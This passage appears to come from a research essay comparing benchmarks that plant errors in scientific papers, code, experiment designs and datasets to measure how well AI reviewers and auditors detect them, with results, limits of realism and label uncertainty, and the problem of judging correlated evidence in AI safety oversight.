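Several groups have planted errors in scientific papers. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, had language models identify a paper's main claims and rewrite passages so that one of the claims no longer held. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting text such as the explanation of how the main outcome was calculated. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, graded their errors as subtle, clear or blatant. Their numerical errors ranged from a changed second decimal place to percentages adding up to more than 100. They also gave the reviewing systems untouched papers to count false alarms.

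In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs, rather than whole papers, from published machine learning research. They typically changed about 2% of the text to introduce a flaw, such as giving a method access to the test data. A model is shown the original and the altered design and must pick the sounder one. It gets credit only if it picks correctly in both orders.

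For code, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) uses model-written programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The bugs were accidental, so they are more natural than inserted ones. The auditing model, from a different company, saw the specification and the visible tests but not the hidden tests.

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) presents artificial datasets with 53 to 65 variables and up to ten million rows. A typical rule hidden in the data might be that customers whose last purchase was more than 47 days ago are six percentage points more likely to leave. The evaluator keeps the causal model that generated the data and tests each proposed rule by changing the relevant variable in that model. This test can confirm a correct rule even if nobody planted it.

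| Study | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 713 papers with one error each | GPT 5 found 39.1%, with ten guesses per paper |
| Litvak | 100 errors in 10 papers | GPT-5.5 found 71, and all systems together found 93 |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 357 errors in 30 papers | The best systems found 70.6% in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning |
| Ebadian and colleagues | 1,858 pairs of experiment designs | Opus 5 chose correctly in 77.9%, against 25% for guessing |
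| Dong | 110 faulty programs and 150 correct ones | Eight readings caught 30.0% and wrongly flagged 16.0% |
| *Searching for What Matters* | 351 hidden rules in 15 datasets | The best system recovered 51%, and 47% of its proposals were right |

The percentages aren't comparable across studies, because the errors differ and some studies didn't count false alarms. People also find such errors hard to spot. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which human reviewers caught roughly 25% to 33% of the flaws planted in a manuscript. AI help doesn't necessarily solve this. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems in code but didn't increase the number of serious problems they found.

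Realistic material can show how a solver or reviewer fails, while a wrong answer to a factoring problem can't. In most of the failures in the data study, the system noticed a relevant variable but got the form of the rule or its conditions wrong. The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's papers were all deletions. The models that Ebadian and colleagues tested often recognized the relevant issue but still chose the flawed design because it was more detailed or followed common practice.

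Dong also tested scientific reports with false results. A program that traced each number to its source caught all 49 reports that did not match their own data or logs. It caught none of the 25 in which the report, data and logs all contained the same false result, while the AI auditor flagged 23 of them. This supports the reply to the third objection, because how hard an error is to find depends on the person or system checking for it.

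### What realism costs

The maker of a semiprime can estimate how hard it will be to factor before anyone tries. Nobody has a formula for how hard it is to find an error in a paper, so researchers have to measure that by running solvers. Even for the much simpler rules of a board game, *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats difficulty as something to measure from players' results, and leaves open how well the rules predict it.

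Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that current models caught nearly all of them. Xi and colleagues discarded an error if the model that wrote it could later find it. After all their filters, 39% of the errors written by Gemini 2.5 Pro remained, but only 7% of those written by GPT 5. The remaining errors are hard for those models to find, but a newer model might catch them easily.

Realism also makes the labels less certain, especially for the hardest items. Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning review 210 of their pairs. From these reviews, they estimate that 86% of the benchmark's items contain a real and consequential flaw. The share was 93% among reviewed items that at least two of three strong models had solved, but 66% among those that all three had missed. Around 100 of the benchmark's 290 items that all three missed may therefore have doubtful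 labels. A supervisor more able than those models could give correct answers on such items and be marked wrong. Factoring problems avoid this because their labels stay certain as they get harder, so the factors of a 2,048-bit semiprime are as certain as those of 8633.

Material that is supposed to be free of errors causes similar trouble. In two of Dong's studies, some of the "clean" items that the auditor flagged did contain real defects, so part of the false-alarm rate reflected the experimenter's mistakes. Of the 110 faulty programs, 57 were missed by every auditor from the first three groups of models. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of these the specification did not settle what the program should do. If they are right, an auditor with only the specification to go by could hardly have been expected to find those faults.

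Litvak adds that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble real ones, or how common each kind is. A system that finds 71% of planted errors could therefore find a much larger or smaller share of real errors.

### When the standard itself is in dispute

The fourth objection, and the hardest to answer, is that the benchmark in *Tampered ML* treats disputed pairs as faulty items, although supervisors often have to resolve such disagreements in real oversight. When reviewers rejected a pair, they usually agreed that the edit had changed the experiment, but not that the edit had clearly made the experiment worse. Some saw a legitimate alternative, or a trade-off that depended on unstated assumptions.

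Bowkis and colleagues give two examples from AI safety. A supervisor must judge how much an experiment on a small test model reveals about a more capable one, and must combine many pieces of evidence that could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose ten papers conclude that a system is safe, and each has one chance in five of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same assumption, and it has one chance in ten of being false, the chance that they are all wrong could be as high as one in ten. Asking more AI reviewers may not help much, because their errors are correlated too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges that was worth only about two independent votes.

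A planted design can test part of this. A maker could generate many sets of reports from a hidden process with a known shared fault, ask a model how likely each set's common conclusion is to be true, and score those probabilities against the planted answers. But the maker would still have decided which reports count as evidence and what would make the conclusion true, and people often disagree about those choices.

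Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes for tasks that depend on judgement. The first is questions that experts can judge but the experiment's supervisors can't. The second is research projects completed after a model's training data ended, which let the experimenter check whether the model reaches the conclusions that later work supported. Both provide an answer to score against, but only for questions that people have been able to settle.
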